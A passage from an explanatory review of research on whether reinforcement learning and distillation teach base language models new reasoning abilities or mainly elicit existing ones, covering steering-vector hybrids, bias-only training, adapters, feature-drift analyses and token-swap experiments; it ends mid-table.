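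An outside attempt to reproduce the October version shows how much grading can matter. Nasvytis (2025), in *Reproducibility Report for ‘Base Models Know How to Reason’*, retrained the vectors for the smallest pair of models and tested it on as many GSM8K problems as the October paper had used. That paper didn't state how it graded answers. Its published code can grade them with GPT-4.1, which is the default, or with a program that extracts the final number. Nasvytis couldn't afford GPT-4.1 and used the program, first as published and then in an extended form that recognized more ways of writing an answer.

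| Model | October paper | Reproduction, original program | Reproduction, extended program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 83.8% | 66.4% | 78.4% |
| Hybrid | 80.8% | 51.8% | 59.4% |
| Thinking | 80.8% | 63.4% | 70.2% |

Changing only the program that extracted the answers moved the scores by 7 to 12 points. With either program, the hybrid scored much lower than the base model, whereas in the October paper it was only 3 points behind. Nasvytis suspects the grading is at fault, partly because some correct hybrid answers ended in an unusual format, but doesn't rule out a bug in the reproduction.

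This is a weak test of the main claim because it covers the one October result where the hybrid hadn't beaten the base model, so a failure there is little evidence about the larger pairs. It is still a good reason to be cautious about small differences between hybrids and base models, since steering can change a model's answer format as well as its reasoning.

### Nine pairs in 2026

The more important change in the 2026 version is a proper comparison of training methods. All but one of the October pairs used distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues now compare four models trained with reinforcement learning, four distilled models and one mixed case. The four reinforcement learning models come from Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project that applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5 base models of different sizes. They are much better suited to the question than the October pairs because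 this training did not use a stronger model's reasoning.

On average, the hybrids recover about 76% of the gap for these four models and 11% for the distilled ones. Venhoff and colleagues therefore apply their slogan only to reinforcement learning and think that distillation installs new mechanisms. In October, they had suggested that distillation, too, might mostly teach a smaller model when to use its strategies, but they changed their minds after seeing the new data.

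Recovery averages 76% but varies widely. On MATH-500, the two smallest Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs recover between 83% and 95% of the gap, while the 7B and 32B pairs recover between 50% and 60%. The small pairs have smaller gaps, so each additional problem the hybrid solves closes a larger share of the gap. In the larger pairs, which matter more for understanding models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the hybrid leaves 40% to 50% of the gap unrecovered. The thinking model's remaining advantage might come from better execution, or from timing that this method fails to transmit.

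In October, the smallest pairs recovered the least, and Venhoff and colleagues suggested that steering directions are less clean in small models. The 2026 results also conflict with that explanation, because the smallest RLVR pairs recover the most. Size may not have been the reason for the October result, since the small models tested then were all distilled.

QwQ-32B is harder to classify. The October version used it as the example of a model trained with RLVR, and its 91% result was the main evidence for the claim about reinforcement learning. In one version of the ICML abstract, Venhoff and colleagues still counted five RL-trained models, and QwQ-32B must have been one of them. The final abstract lists it separately as mixed. However, the stated average of 11% for distillation seems to include it, because the twelve results for the purely distilled pairs average 8.5%.

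The overall contrast holds even if QwQ-32B is moved to the reinforcement learning group, which would then average roughly 65%. But the move means that the best evidence in October and the best evidence in 2026 come from different models, and that the later results don't confirm the earlier one.

The comparison also involves only two training recipes. The four RLVR models come from one project, and the four distilled models all come from DeepSeek and learned from a single teacher's output. Any difference between the recipes, such as solution length or the choice of problems, could contribute to the difference between 76% and 11%. Results from a second family of RLVR models would help a lot.

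### No backtracking to trigger

Venhoff and colleagues found no category for backtracking in the four Open-Reasoner-Zero models. In the 7B model, they found categories for headings, calculations, given data, standard equations, background knowledge and conclusions. The 32B model has a category for weighing options, with sentences like "But this scenario is less likely", but none for sentences like "Wait, but wait", which have their own category in a distilled model. This fits Kou and colleagues' finding that Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B hardly ever writes "wait".

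An autoencoder with only 10 or 15 categories can easily miss a rare behavior, so these models may still backtrack occasionally. But a hybrid can't trigger a behavior for which it has no vector. The high recovery for RLVR therefore supports the claim for subgoal setting, which appears in several of the categories, and for orderly calculation. It provides almost no evidence about backtracking, the behavior that started the dispute.

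This also suggests that the contrast between the training methods may reflect writing style rather than ability. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so its sentences probably stay close to what the base model might have written. A distilled model learns to write like DeepSeek-R1, including the phrases that express hesitation or reconsideration. The base model should therefore be less likely to produce the distilled model's sentences, whether or not they involve any new ability.

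The other main result of the 2026 version is open to the same doubt. Venhoff and colleagues report that category vectors reach a far lower loss when the categories come from RLVR models, and they present this as an independent finding that agrees with the recovery figures. But loss measures how probable the thinking model's exact wording becomes, and wording familiar to the base model starts out more probable. The two findings also aren't independent, because the hybrids use the same vectors on which the loss was measured. Poor vectors for distilled models would produce both results.

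### Weak vectors or new mechanisms

For distilled models, a low recovery could mean that the base model lacks the mechanism or that the researchers failed to find the right trigger. A steering vector adds the same numbers at one layer each time, and a behavior that depends on details of the text may need something more flexible. Failure to trigger a behavior this way is therefore much weaker evidence that the base model lacks the mechanism than success is that the model has it.

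The October results make this more than a theoretical worry. In those results, the distilled 14B and 32B models recovered about 60% of the gap on MATH-500. The 2026 average over all distilled pairs and benchmarks is 8.5%, so at least some of the earlier results have presumably dropped a lot, even though the base models hadn't lost any mechanisms.

The steering settings made a large difference even within the October version. For the three smaller base models, Venhoff and colleagues also report results with fewer options for steering strength and for how much preceding text to steer.

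| Base model, with distilled partner | Benchmark | Recovered, narrow settings | Recovered, wide settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 36.8% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GSM8K | 0% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MATH-500 | 38.8% | 60.4% |

An experimenter who tried only the narrow settings on GSM8K might have concluded that Qwen2.5-14B lacked its distilled partner's mechanisms. Most of the improvement with the wide settings may come from gentler steering, since they allowed a strength as low as 0.1, which the hybrids used more than any other.

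There is some separate evidence that distillation adds something new. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, compared Qwen models with their fine-tuned versions, using a crosscoder like that of Troitskii and colleagues. They found reasoning directions unique to the distilled models that could push them into overthinking or into a more incisive mode. But many of the features that Troitskii and colleagues linked to "wait" were shared with the base model. So distillation probably reuses some representations and adds others, though we can't tell from the 11% in what proportion.

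### How much the thinking model gives away

For RLVR models, the hybrid may do well because the thinking model supplies more than timing. The thinking model reads the whole text, picks a category and then chooses among the base model's candidate tokens. If it has already worked out how the solution should proceed, its choices might guide the base model toward that solution.

Venhoff and colleagues reply that 15 vectors can't contain enough information to produce the right tokens for hundreds of different problems. This is convincing about the vectors, but it doesn't address the steering choices, which the thinking model makes anew for each problem. In the October experiment with QwQ-32B, the program steered about 98 tokens per problem on MATH-500, each time using one of 10 categories and one of 6 strengths. Those 60 options amount to 5.9 bits per steered token, or about 580 bits per problem,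 whereas specifying a whole number below 1,000 takes only 10 bits.

This is an upper limit and certainly far above what happens in practice, because many of the 60 options would lead to the same token and the thinking model can select only from tokens that the steered base model proposes. Still, at many points in mathematics, a single token such as a plus or minus sign determines whether the solution is correct. If one strength gives "+" and another "−", the thinking model's preference corrects the error, and the program would record this as ordinary steering.

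The experiment with random vectors partly answers the objection. If choosing among candidates were enough, random vectors should have helped too, as long as they produced different candidates. They gave 77.2%, hardly more than the general vector alone. But the random vectors had a length of 1, and the method doesn't hold the trained vectors to that length. If the trained vectors were much longer, the random ones may have changed the base model's output so little that the candidates were nearly identical. Random vectors of matching length would be a better control, and so would a hybrid that fixes the strength in advance and doesn't use the thinking model to score candidates.

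Another concern is that the vectors, which come from the thinking model's sentences, might add a little to the base model's abilities as well as trigger those it already has. This is less worrying because the vectors contain few trained values, and because vectors trained on questions about law, economics and physics helped with competition mathematics. But Venhoff and colleagues give results only for mathematics, where base models' training data includes a great deal of worked reasoning. It would be informative to test a hybrid in a field where that data includes few worked solutions.

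Some of the recovered gap may come from better handling of the prompt rather than from reasoning. Liu and colleagues showed that a bad template can hide much of what a base model can do. The base model and the hybrid get the same prompt, so the comparison between them is fair in that respect, but the base model may still handle that prompt badly and the general vector may fix this. The hybrid would then recover part of the gap because the vector gets the base model to finish its solution and state an answer. That would still count against the view that reinforcement learning builds new abilities, but it wouldn't show that the training taught the model when to reason.

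### Why one vector failed and others worked

Ward and colleagues found that their backtracking vector had no effect on the base model Llama-3.1-8B, which appears to contradict the hybrid results. Two differences between the experiments probably explain most of the discrepancy. First, Ward and colleagues computed their vector as a difference of means, while Venhoff and colleagues optimized each of theirs to change what the base model writes. Second, Ward and colleagues used a distilled thinking model, and according to the 2026 account, the base model should lack the mechanism in that case.

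The October version includes the same two models. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B choosing when to steer, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 37.8% to 63.4% on GSM8K, so optimized vectors can help this base model. On the harder MATH-500 problems, it improved only from 27.8% to 29.6%, while the thinking model scored 79.8%. The steering there most often promoted planning and calculation, which together made up over 40% of the steered tokens. This is compatible with the failure that Ward and colleagues reported, because base Llama may respond well to steering toward planning its next step and hardly at all to steering toward backtracking.

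The distilled Llama has a category for checking earlier steps, with sentences like "Wait, hold on, is that correct?". Adding that category's optimized vector to base Llama and counting how often the model changes course would show whether the type of vector made the difference. Repeating this for reinforcement learning would require an RLVR model that often backtracks, and the Open-Reasoner-Zero models don't. OLMo-3 would be a candidate if its base model hadn't already learned from thinking models' output.

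## How small a trained change is enough, and what changes inside

A hybrid model needs a thinking model running beside it to choose when and how to steer. In a simpler experiment without the thinking model, researchers freeze the base model, add one constant vector to the output of each layer, and train only those vectors with reinforcement learning. If this works as well as ordinary training, which can change every weight, then nearly all of the reasoning ability must come from the base model's own weights.

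### One constant vector per layer

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues ran this experiment on seven models, six of them base models. Each layer's vector is the same for every problem and token. A solution earned a reward only if it had the correct answer in a required box.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and its activations have 4,096 numbers, so the vectors contain 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 trained numbers, about 0.0016% of the model's 8 billion weights. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The last column is calculated from these averages with the usual formula.

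| Model | Untrained | Vectors only | Full training | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3% | 23.2% | 22.7% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 36.4% | 37.1% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1% | 42.3% | 41.3% | 107% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1% | 33.9% | 33.6% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8% | 43.3% | 43.5% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9% | 9.1% | 11.5% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7% | 26.1% | 26.1% | 100% |

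The vectors do about as well as full training for every Qwen model, but not for base Llama. Other researchers found few reasoning behaviors in the Llama family before training.

Some of the recovered gap is probably just answer formatting. Untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B solves 0.9% of MATH-500 here, but Zeng and colleagues measured an average of 18.5% for the same model on a partly different set of benchmarks. A model that rarely puts its answer in the box can improve a lot by learning to do so, and a constant vector should be able to teach it that. The full training is also fairly modest. It brought Qwen2.5-7B to 77.3% on MATH-500, compared with at least 81.4% for the Open-Reasoner-Zero model of the same size. Longer training might open a gap that the vectors can't close.

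Sinii and colleagues also used the logit lens to see which words the vectors promote in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on GSM8K. At layer 17 the words included "correctness" and "confirmation", and at layer 30 "because", "therefore" and "however". The researchers suggest that the model uses its middle layers to verify steps. But at layer 2, the vector promoted programming terms and names such as "Pelosi", which they attribute to the names in GSM8K's word problems. OpenAI's o3 sorted the 50 most promoted words at each layer into themes, but a language model can probably find a theme in almost any 50 words.

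### Small adapters for distillation

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, asked a similar question about distillation. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, and trained it on 1,000 reasoning texts by DeepSeek-R1. Their method, a rank-1 adapter, adds two trained vectors *a* and *b* to a weight matrix *W*, so that an input *x* gives

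output = *Wx* + *b*(*a* · *x*)

The product *a* · *x* is a single number that sets how strongly the adapter pushes in direction *b*, so an adapter, unlike a constant vector, can act on some tokens and not others. Each of seven matrices in all 64 layers gets one adapter, and the 448 adapters together have less than 0.03% as many trained numbers as the model has weights.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Adapters | Full fine-tuning | Gap recovered |
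|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the 73% means 8 more problems solved out of a possible 11.

This seems to conflict with the hybrid model results, which recovered only about 11% of the gap for distilled models. One explanation is that category vectors were a poor way to trigger behaviors the base model already had. Another is that the adapters, which learned directly from R1's text and can respond to each token, may have stored some of R1's procedures. The accuracy figures are consistent with both. The starting model had also already gone through instruction training, and the distillation used only 1,000 examples, compared with DeepSeek's 800,000. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that training on larger datasets probably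 builds circuits that training on theirs does not.

One adapter fires consistently on the word "Wait", and others fire on mathematical symbols. But when the researchers tried to steer the model with the adapters' directions, they saw no effect until they used more than 50 times the normal strength, and then the model wrote "Wait" repeatedly. They call these experiments inconclusive. An adapter that fires on "Wait" may be responding to a backtrack that has already started.

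### When a constant vector stops working

In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for where constant vectors fail. This matters because a method that always succeeded would be useless as a test of what a model already contains. They trained a teacher with reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, code or instruction following, then froze the original model and trained one vector per chosen layer to imitate the teacher. On most tasks, the vectors recovered over 85% of the teacher's gain.

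The vectors did much worse with teachers that were not produced by reinforcement learning, and some runs collapsed. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the student's and the teacher's output. Constant vectors, adapters and full training performed about equally when the outputs were close, but full training did best and constant vectors worst when they were far apart. This closely resembles the contrast between RLVR and distillation in the hybrid experiments, and it supports the suspicion that the contrast partly reflects how familiar the teacher's text is to the student.

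The vectors also failed when placed near the output. Letting a vector's strength vary from token to token improved results there, while adding the same number of constant parameters did not. When a constant vector is added in an early or middle layer, the many layers after it can give it different effects in different contexts, but few layers remain to do this near the output.

All the students were already thinking models, either distilled from R1 or from the Qwen3 family. These experiments therefore show how little a further round of reinforcement learning changes a thinking model, not how close a base model is to a thinking model.

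### From a small change to an ability already present

Sinii and colleagues count their result as evidence that reasoning training amplifies what base models already do. This inference assumes that a small number of trained parameters can't produce a new computation, but in a neural network they can. Suppose an artificial neuron receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and activates when their sum exceeds 1.5. It activates only if both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". If training adds a constant 1 to the sum, the neuron activates when at least one input is 1, so it now computes "or", although training added only one number and left the original weights unchanged.

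Reinforcement learning can search for many such shifts at once across 32 layers. At 16 bits each, Llama's 131,072 numbers take up only 262 kilobytes, as much as the text of a short novel.

Still, the vectors can't contain a separate instruction for each problem, so the frozen weights have to supply the arithmetic, the theorems and any response to a particular error. The Qwen results are therefore good evidence that most of the necessary components were already in the base weights, and weaker evidence that they were already combined into a working procedure for, say, checking an answer.

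The results fit less neatly with the idea that training teaches a model *when* to reason, because a constant vector is the same at every token. The vector could still change the timing indirectly, for example by lowering the threshold for checking everywhere, so that the model checks wherever the base model's existing signal of doubt crosses it. But it could also make the model more thorough throughout, as Venhoff and colleagues' general vector seemed to do. Accuracy doesn't distinguish these two effects, but counting the model's checks before and after adding the vector would help.

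More than one set of vectors can work. With a small distilled Qwen model, Cai and colleagues trained a vector for each layer, then a second set perpendicular to the first, and so on. The model scored 67.5% on a science benchmark with the first set and still scored 62.0% with the eighth. Finding a direction that improves reasoning therefore doesn't show that a single special direction controls it. A good control would be to train such vectors on a task that the base model demonstrably can't do. If they matched full training there too, we could infer little from their small size about what was present in the model beforehand.

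### Formatting changes first

Another approach is to look at which internal features change during training. Researchers can track these features with a sparse autoencoder, whose list of features is called its dictionary. If they train a new dictionary for each checkpoint, feature 500 in one has nothing to do with feature 500 in the next. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, therefore trained a single dictionary on activations from the starting model and all its checkpoints together. For each feature *f* they calculated

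drift(*f*) = average activation at the last checkpoint − average activation at the start

They trained their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO for 600 steps and saved a checkpoint every 50. The dictionary for layer 27 of 28 had 12,288 features, of which 32 could be active at a time.

Only about ten features changed substantially. The features that grew stronger fired on arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, and breaks between paragraphs or steps. Those that weakened fired on the people, objects and units in a problem, and on connecting text. About 86% of the total amplification had happened by step 50, mostly in formatting features. Step 50 was the first checkpoint after the start, so the order of the earlier changes is unknown.

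It makes sense that formatting changes first, because the reward required a specific format. The starting model reached the right answer 27.5% of the time but put an answer in the required wrapper in only 9.2% of its responses, so it earned a reward 5.0% of the time. Learning only to use the wrapper could have raised that rate fivefold.

| Model | Correct and in the wrapper | Correct in any format | Uses the wrapper |
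|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model, steered with amplified features | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Adding the amplified features to the starting model reproduced the whole gain in the first column. (The abstract puts the share at around 80%.) Du and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly elicits capabilities the model already has. This is convincing for formatting, but correctness in any format rose by only 3.3 points in this run, well within the margin of error, so there was hardly any improvement in reasoning for the features to explain. When they continued training for another 2,000 steps, correctness in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The steering experiment doesn't address this later, slower gain, which is what matters for the dispute.

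The dictionary also leaves about half of the variance in the activations unexplained, so it would miss a change in that half. Du and colleagues also measured drift at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its solution, so their measurement would barely pick up a feature that matters only when the model detects a mistake halfway through.

### Twenty-nine problems that training fixed

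Du and colleagues tested whether the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B could already produce the new solutions it gave after reinforcement learning. They selected 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose its most probable token, and that the trained model got right. They then sampled 64 solutions to each problem from the base model.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
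|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by the base model | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model solved all 29 problems at least once, and nearly a quarter of its individual attempts succeeded. It could often solve these problems but missed them on its most probable path.

The result is clear but narrow, because GSM8K is easy and some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses. With only 29 problems, even a model with a perfect score could be unable to solve up to about 10% of such problems. Harder benchmarks and more attempts are a better test of whether training adds solutions.

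Putting worked examples in the prompt, with no training, also recovers less of the gain from reinforcement learning on harder problems. On GSM8K, the examples raised the untrained model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, compared with 76.0% after reinforcement learning, so they recovered 97% of the gain. On the harder MATH-500, they raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after reinforcement learning, which is 36% of the gain.

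### Features that matter but can't be injected

Du and colleagues also searched for features involved in the reasoning itself. They selected a small set that was active in the base model's rare correct solutions, distinguished hard mathematical prompts from trivial ones, grew on several benchmarks, and was prominent late in a solution. Removing this set from the trained model reduced its accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Removing the reasoning features barely affected results on tests of logical deduction and general knowledge, so the effect was specific to arithmetic.

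Switching these features on in the base model helped much less than it should have if the model only needed a trigger. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by about 34 points. Adding the features as a constant did not reproduce that gain, and holding them at a chosen level raised accuracy by at most 6 points. The features stayed active throughout a solution in the trained model but faded in the base model. Du and colleagues think the features reflect a computation that the model has to sustain, and that adding a fixed direction cannot reproduce it.

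That seems right, and it is a problem for the simplest version of the trigger idea. The features may be a product of successful arithmetic, in which case forcing them on would not improve the arithmetic. But the failure is only weak evidence that the base model lacks the ability. The main dictionary describes the second-to-last layer, and Cai and colleagues found that constant vectors do badly near the output even when trained for the purpose. Vectors spread over all layers, like those of Sinii and colleagues, recovered far more.

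### Thirteen features that seem to be new

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, and argues that reinforcement learning built 13 features from scratch. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO for 58 steps and tracked 24,576 features at layer 16. The 13 features had scores near zero in the first few checkpoints and clearly positive scores by the end.

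They describe four of the 13 features. One fires on the phrase "The final answer is" followed by a box, one on the openings of structured steps such as "Identify the condition", one on "we can write" before a new equation, and one on verbs such as "test" and "using". The first is a formatting feature, similar to those that Du and colleagues saw growing, and the second is nearly one. None of the four is for backtracking. The two studies therefore agree more about what changes than their conclusions suggest, and disagree mainly about whether what changes is new.

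The case for "new" depends on a score that compares each feature's activity on reasoning words, such as "therefore", with its activity elsewhere:

score = (share of activation on reasoning words) × *H*^α − (share of activation on other words)

Each share is the feature's average activation divided by the total for all features. *H* runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the feature responds evenly to different groups of reasoning words, and α sets how much this evenness affects the score. If *H* is 1 and a feature accounts for 0.1% of the activation on both kinds of words, its score is zero even though it is active on both, so a score near zero doesn't show that a feature was absent.

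The timing is also uncertain. The "early" scores come from the first five checkpoints of training, steps 2 to 10, not from the base model. The researchers trained their dictionary only on the final checkpoint, so it describes the final model best. It also keeps only the strongest features at each token, which means a feature that grows steadily can stay below the cutoff for a while and then seem to appear suddenly. And a feature for "The final answer is" can't be detected until the model writes that phrase. Running the same finished solutions through the base model, as in the search for a backtracking direction in Llama, would show whether it already responded to them.

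New features are not necessarily useful. The researchers also trained separate models on easy, medium and hard problems and counted the features that emerged in only one of the models.

| Training problems | Features that emerged only here | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (solved in all 8 attempts) | 5 | 33.6% |
| Medium | 4 | 38.1% |
| Hard (failed in all 8 attempts) | 35 | 31.9% |

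The untrained model averaged 30.9%. Hard problems produced by far the most new features and the least improvement. A few of the 35 features correspond to words like "implies" and "assume", but the paper considers most of the rest likely to be statistical artifacts.

### Tic-tac-toe

It is feasible to list everything a model might need to know to play tic-tac-toe, but hard to do so for competition mathematics. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to train three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to choose the best move in any of the game's 5,478 legal positions. The models found the best move 27% to 76% of the time after training, compared with 0.4% to 8.0% before. The untrained models were forced to use the required format, so formatting can't explain the improvement.

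They then trained simple classifiers to predict properties of the board from the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B before and after reinforcement learning. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Property of the position | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stage of the game | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Strategic situation (a move that wins or must block) | 0.861 | 0.856 |
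| Which boards are rotations or reflections of each other | 0.686 | 0.684 |

The first two scores couldn't have risen, but the other two had room to improve and didn't. Training did change how prominent each property was. In a two-dimensional map of the activations at layer 12, positions separated mainly by whose turn it was before training, and mainly by stage of the game afterward. Nagar and Tan conclude that reinforcement learning reorganized the features without adding information about these concepts.

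A model can also represent something without using it. The classifiers separated legal boards from impossible ones perfectly, yet the trained model answered both with ordinary moves. To find where the model chooses its move, Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of boards with different best moves and copied activations from one board's run into the other's. Copying at layer 25 of 28 made the model choose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without copying. Copying at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. So the model apparently doesn't choose its move in the reorganized middle layer that gives the paper its main result.

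That leaves most of the large gain in accuracy unexplained. Training may have taught the models to use strategic information they already had, which would fit the view that base models contain the parts. But it may also have built a procedure for choosing moves, one that none of the classifiers was trained to detect. Nagar and Tan tested only a fixed list of properties, at 11 of the 28 layers and at the last token of the prompt. They point out that they would have missed anything the model computed while writing its reasoning, which is when checking and backtracking take place.

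## Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

Researchers can also study what training changed by comparing the two models' choices token by token. At any point in a solution, they can look up which token each model would write next and replace the base model's choice with the trained model's. Zhang and colleagues used such swaps to test several explanations of the gain from RLVR on one base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained it using GRPO without a supervised stage, then had both versions attempt 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, 16 times each. Pass@1 was 10.00% for the base model and 19.32% for the trained one, so each explanation has to account for a gain of 9.32 points.

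### The replacement rule

Both models read the text written so far. Let *b*ₜ be the token that the base model finds most probable at position *t*, and *r*ₜ the trained model's favorite. The next token is then

- *r*ₜ, if *b*ₜ and *r*ₜ differ;
- a random draw from the base model's probabilities, if they are the same.

The two models' favorite tokens differ in about 4% of the text, at places called disagreement positions. The trained model supplies the tokens there, and the base model writes the rest. This rule raises pass@1 to 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain (95% interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, it recovered between 86.5% and 106.6% of the gain for three pairs of models, one of them based on Llama-3.2-3B.

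Four percent comes to about 250 borrowed tokens per response. They also lengthen the base model's responses from an average of 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the trained model's average of 6,504.

### Why a small edit can redirect a solution

A language model conditions each token on everything before it, so a borrowed token affects all the text that follows. The probability of a whole response is a product:

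*p*(response) = *p*(*y*₁) × *p*(*y*₂ | *y*₁) × *p*(*y*₃ | *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

Because these probabilities multiply, modest improvements at a few choices produce a large improvement overall, as in the earlier example of a ten-step solution. Two models can therefore have very different success rates even if they differ at only ten places in a text of thousands of tokens.

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) swapped tokens in both directions between Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained with RLVR. One version, SimpleRL, used GRPO, and the other used DAPO, a variant that allows larger updates. While one model generated the text, they drew the next token from the other model whenever the two models' next-token probabilities differed by more than a set threshold. The table gives results on AIME 2024 and counts only swaps that changed a token.

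| Model writing most of the text | Source of borrowed tokens | Borrowed per response | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the researchers allowed more swaps, so the gain seems to come from many choices rather than one decisive insight. The base-model tokens that erased the gain when swapped in mostly looked sensible in context. These swaps are weaker evidence than swaps in the other direction, though, because one bad step can spoil a correct solution, and many kinds of interference would lower accuracy.

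The recoveries are high partly because, where the models agree, the base model writes roughly what the trained model would have written anyway. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) reports that swaps reproduce the trained model's accuracy exactly, but in that experiment both models always chose their most probable token. If the program takes the trained model's token at every disagreement, the result is the trained model's own text. Zhang and colleagues sample from the base model where the two models' most probable tokens match, so their 90.5% was not guaranteed, but a high figure was likely.

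Meng and colleagues prove a version of this point. Suppose the program leaves a position alone only if the divergence between the two models' predictions there (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) is at most ε. Then

divergence between mixed text and trained model's text ≤ ε × average number of positions left alone

With ε = 0.00001 and 1,000 such positions, the total is at most 0.01. The two accuracies can then differ by at most about 7 percentage points, by a standard inequality.

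The more informative result is therefore how rarely the two models disagree. Disagreement is more common after some other kinds of training. Meng and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning changed the same Qwen model's predictions at far more positions than RLVR did. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had to replace about 20% of tokens to close 91% of the pass@8 gap between Llama-3.1-8B and its R1-distilled version.

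### Tokens the base model was already considering

Akgül and colleagues compared four pairs of base and trained Qwen models on MATH-500 and found that the tokens RLVR promotes always ranked among the base model's five most probable. Researchers who think RLVR adds little often cite this finding. The two models' most probable tokens differed at 1% to 4% of positions. At these positions, the trained model's top token ranked just below second in the base model's list on average, and the base model was far more uncertain than usual. Swapping in a random token from the base model's top 20 didn't help, so it matters which alternative is chosen.

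"Always" is slightly too strong, since the paper's table lists a few tokens from outside the top five, roughly 1% to 3% of the disagreements. Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern in the larger Qwen model. Where predictions clearly diverged, the trained model's most likely token was in the base model's top three over 90% of the time for SimpleRL and over 80% for DAPO. But about 5% of DAPO's most likely tokens had a base probability below 1%. Meng and colleagues suspect that these rare cases matter, since they are more common in the stronger model.

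Ranking in the top five is also an easy test to pass, because wrong tokens can rank that high too. And since the probabilities multiply, tokens that are each plausible under the base model can still form a solution it would almost never generate.

### Sharpening the base model's preferences

If the right tokens already rank highly, perhaps sampling only needs to favor the base model's more probable outputs more strongly. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposes a way to do this without training, called power sampling, and reports single-attempt results on par with reinforcement learning. Power sampling draws whole solutions with probability proportional to *p*^α, where *p* is a solution's probability under the base model and α is greater than 1, so probable solutions are drawn even more often. Because no program can list every solution, the method approximates this distribution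 by repeatedly rewriting parts of a draft and favoring versions with higher probability under the base model.

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's probabilities separately, as Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) explain in a later paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*. Suppose the first token can be A (60%), which leads to ten equally likely solutions, or B (40%), which leads to only one. A low temperature favors A. Power sampling with α = 4 favors B by about 200 to 1, because B's single solution has a probability of 40% and each of A's has a probability of 6%.

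Zhang and colleagues got much weaker results from power sampling than its inventors did. With α = 4, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the trained model scored 84.4%. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain over always choosing the most probable token. Power sampling scored 13.75% on the 2025 problems, compared with 13.33% for the simpler method, and 9.58% on the 2024 problems, compared with 16.67%.

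The sampler may be partly responsible. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. All methods had the same limit of 8,192 tokens, which long or repetitive solutions can easily reach. But a better sampler might not help. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that approximating the sharpened distribution more closely can expose pathological behavior that the usual samplers avoid only because they fail to converge. It also found that accurate sharpening helps only when the model is already reasonably good at the task. On AIME, the base model fails nine times out of ten, so its most probable solutions are presumably often wrong.

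### Starting with "Alright"

Every AIME response written under the replacement rule starts with "Alright", because the trained model usually opens with "Alright, I have this problem". The base model would mostly have started with "To" or "Assistant", so Zhang and colleagues forced this opening on it and let it write the rest alone. They also ran a version in which the trained model only located the disagreement positions, and the base model's own most likely token was used there. The last column is calculated from their accuracies, except for the 90.5%, which they reported.

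| Condition | Pass@1 | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.00% | 0% |
| Opening "Alright, I" | 11.61% | 17% |
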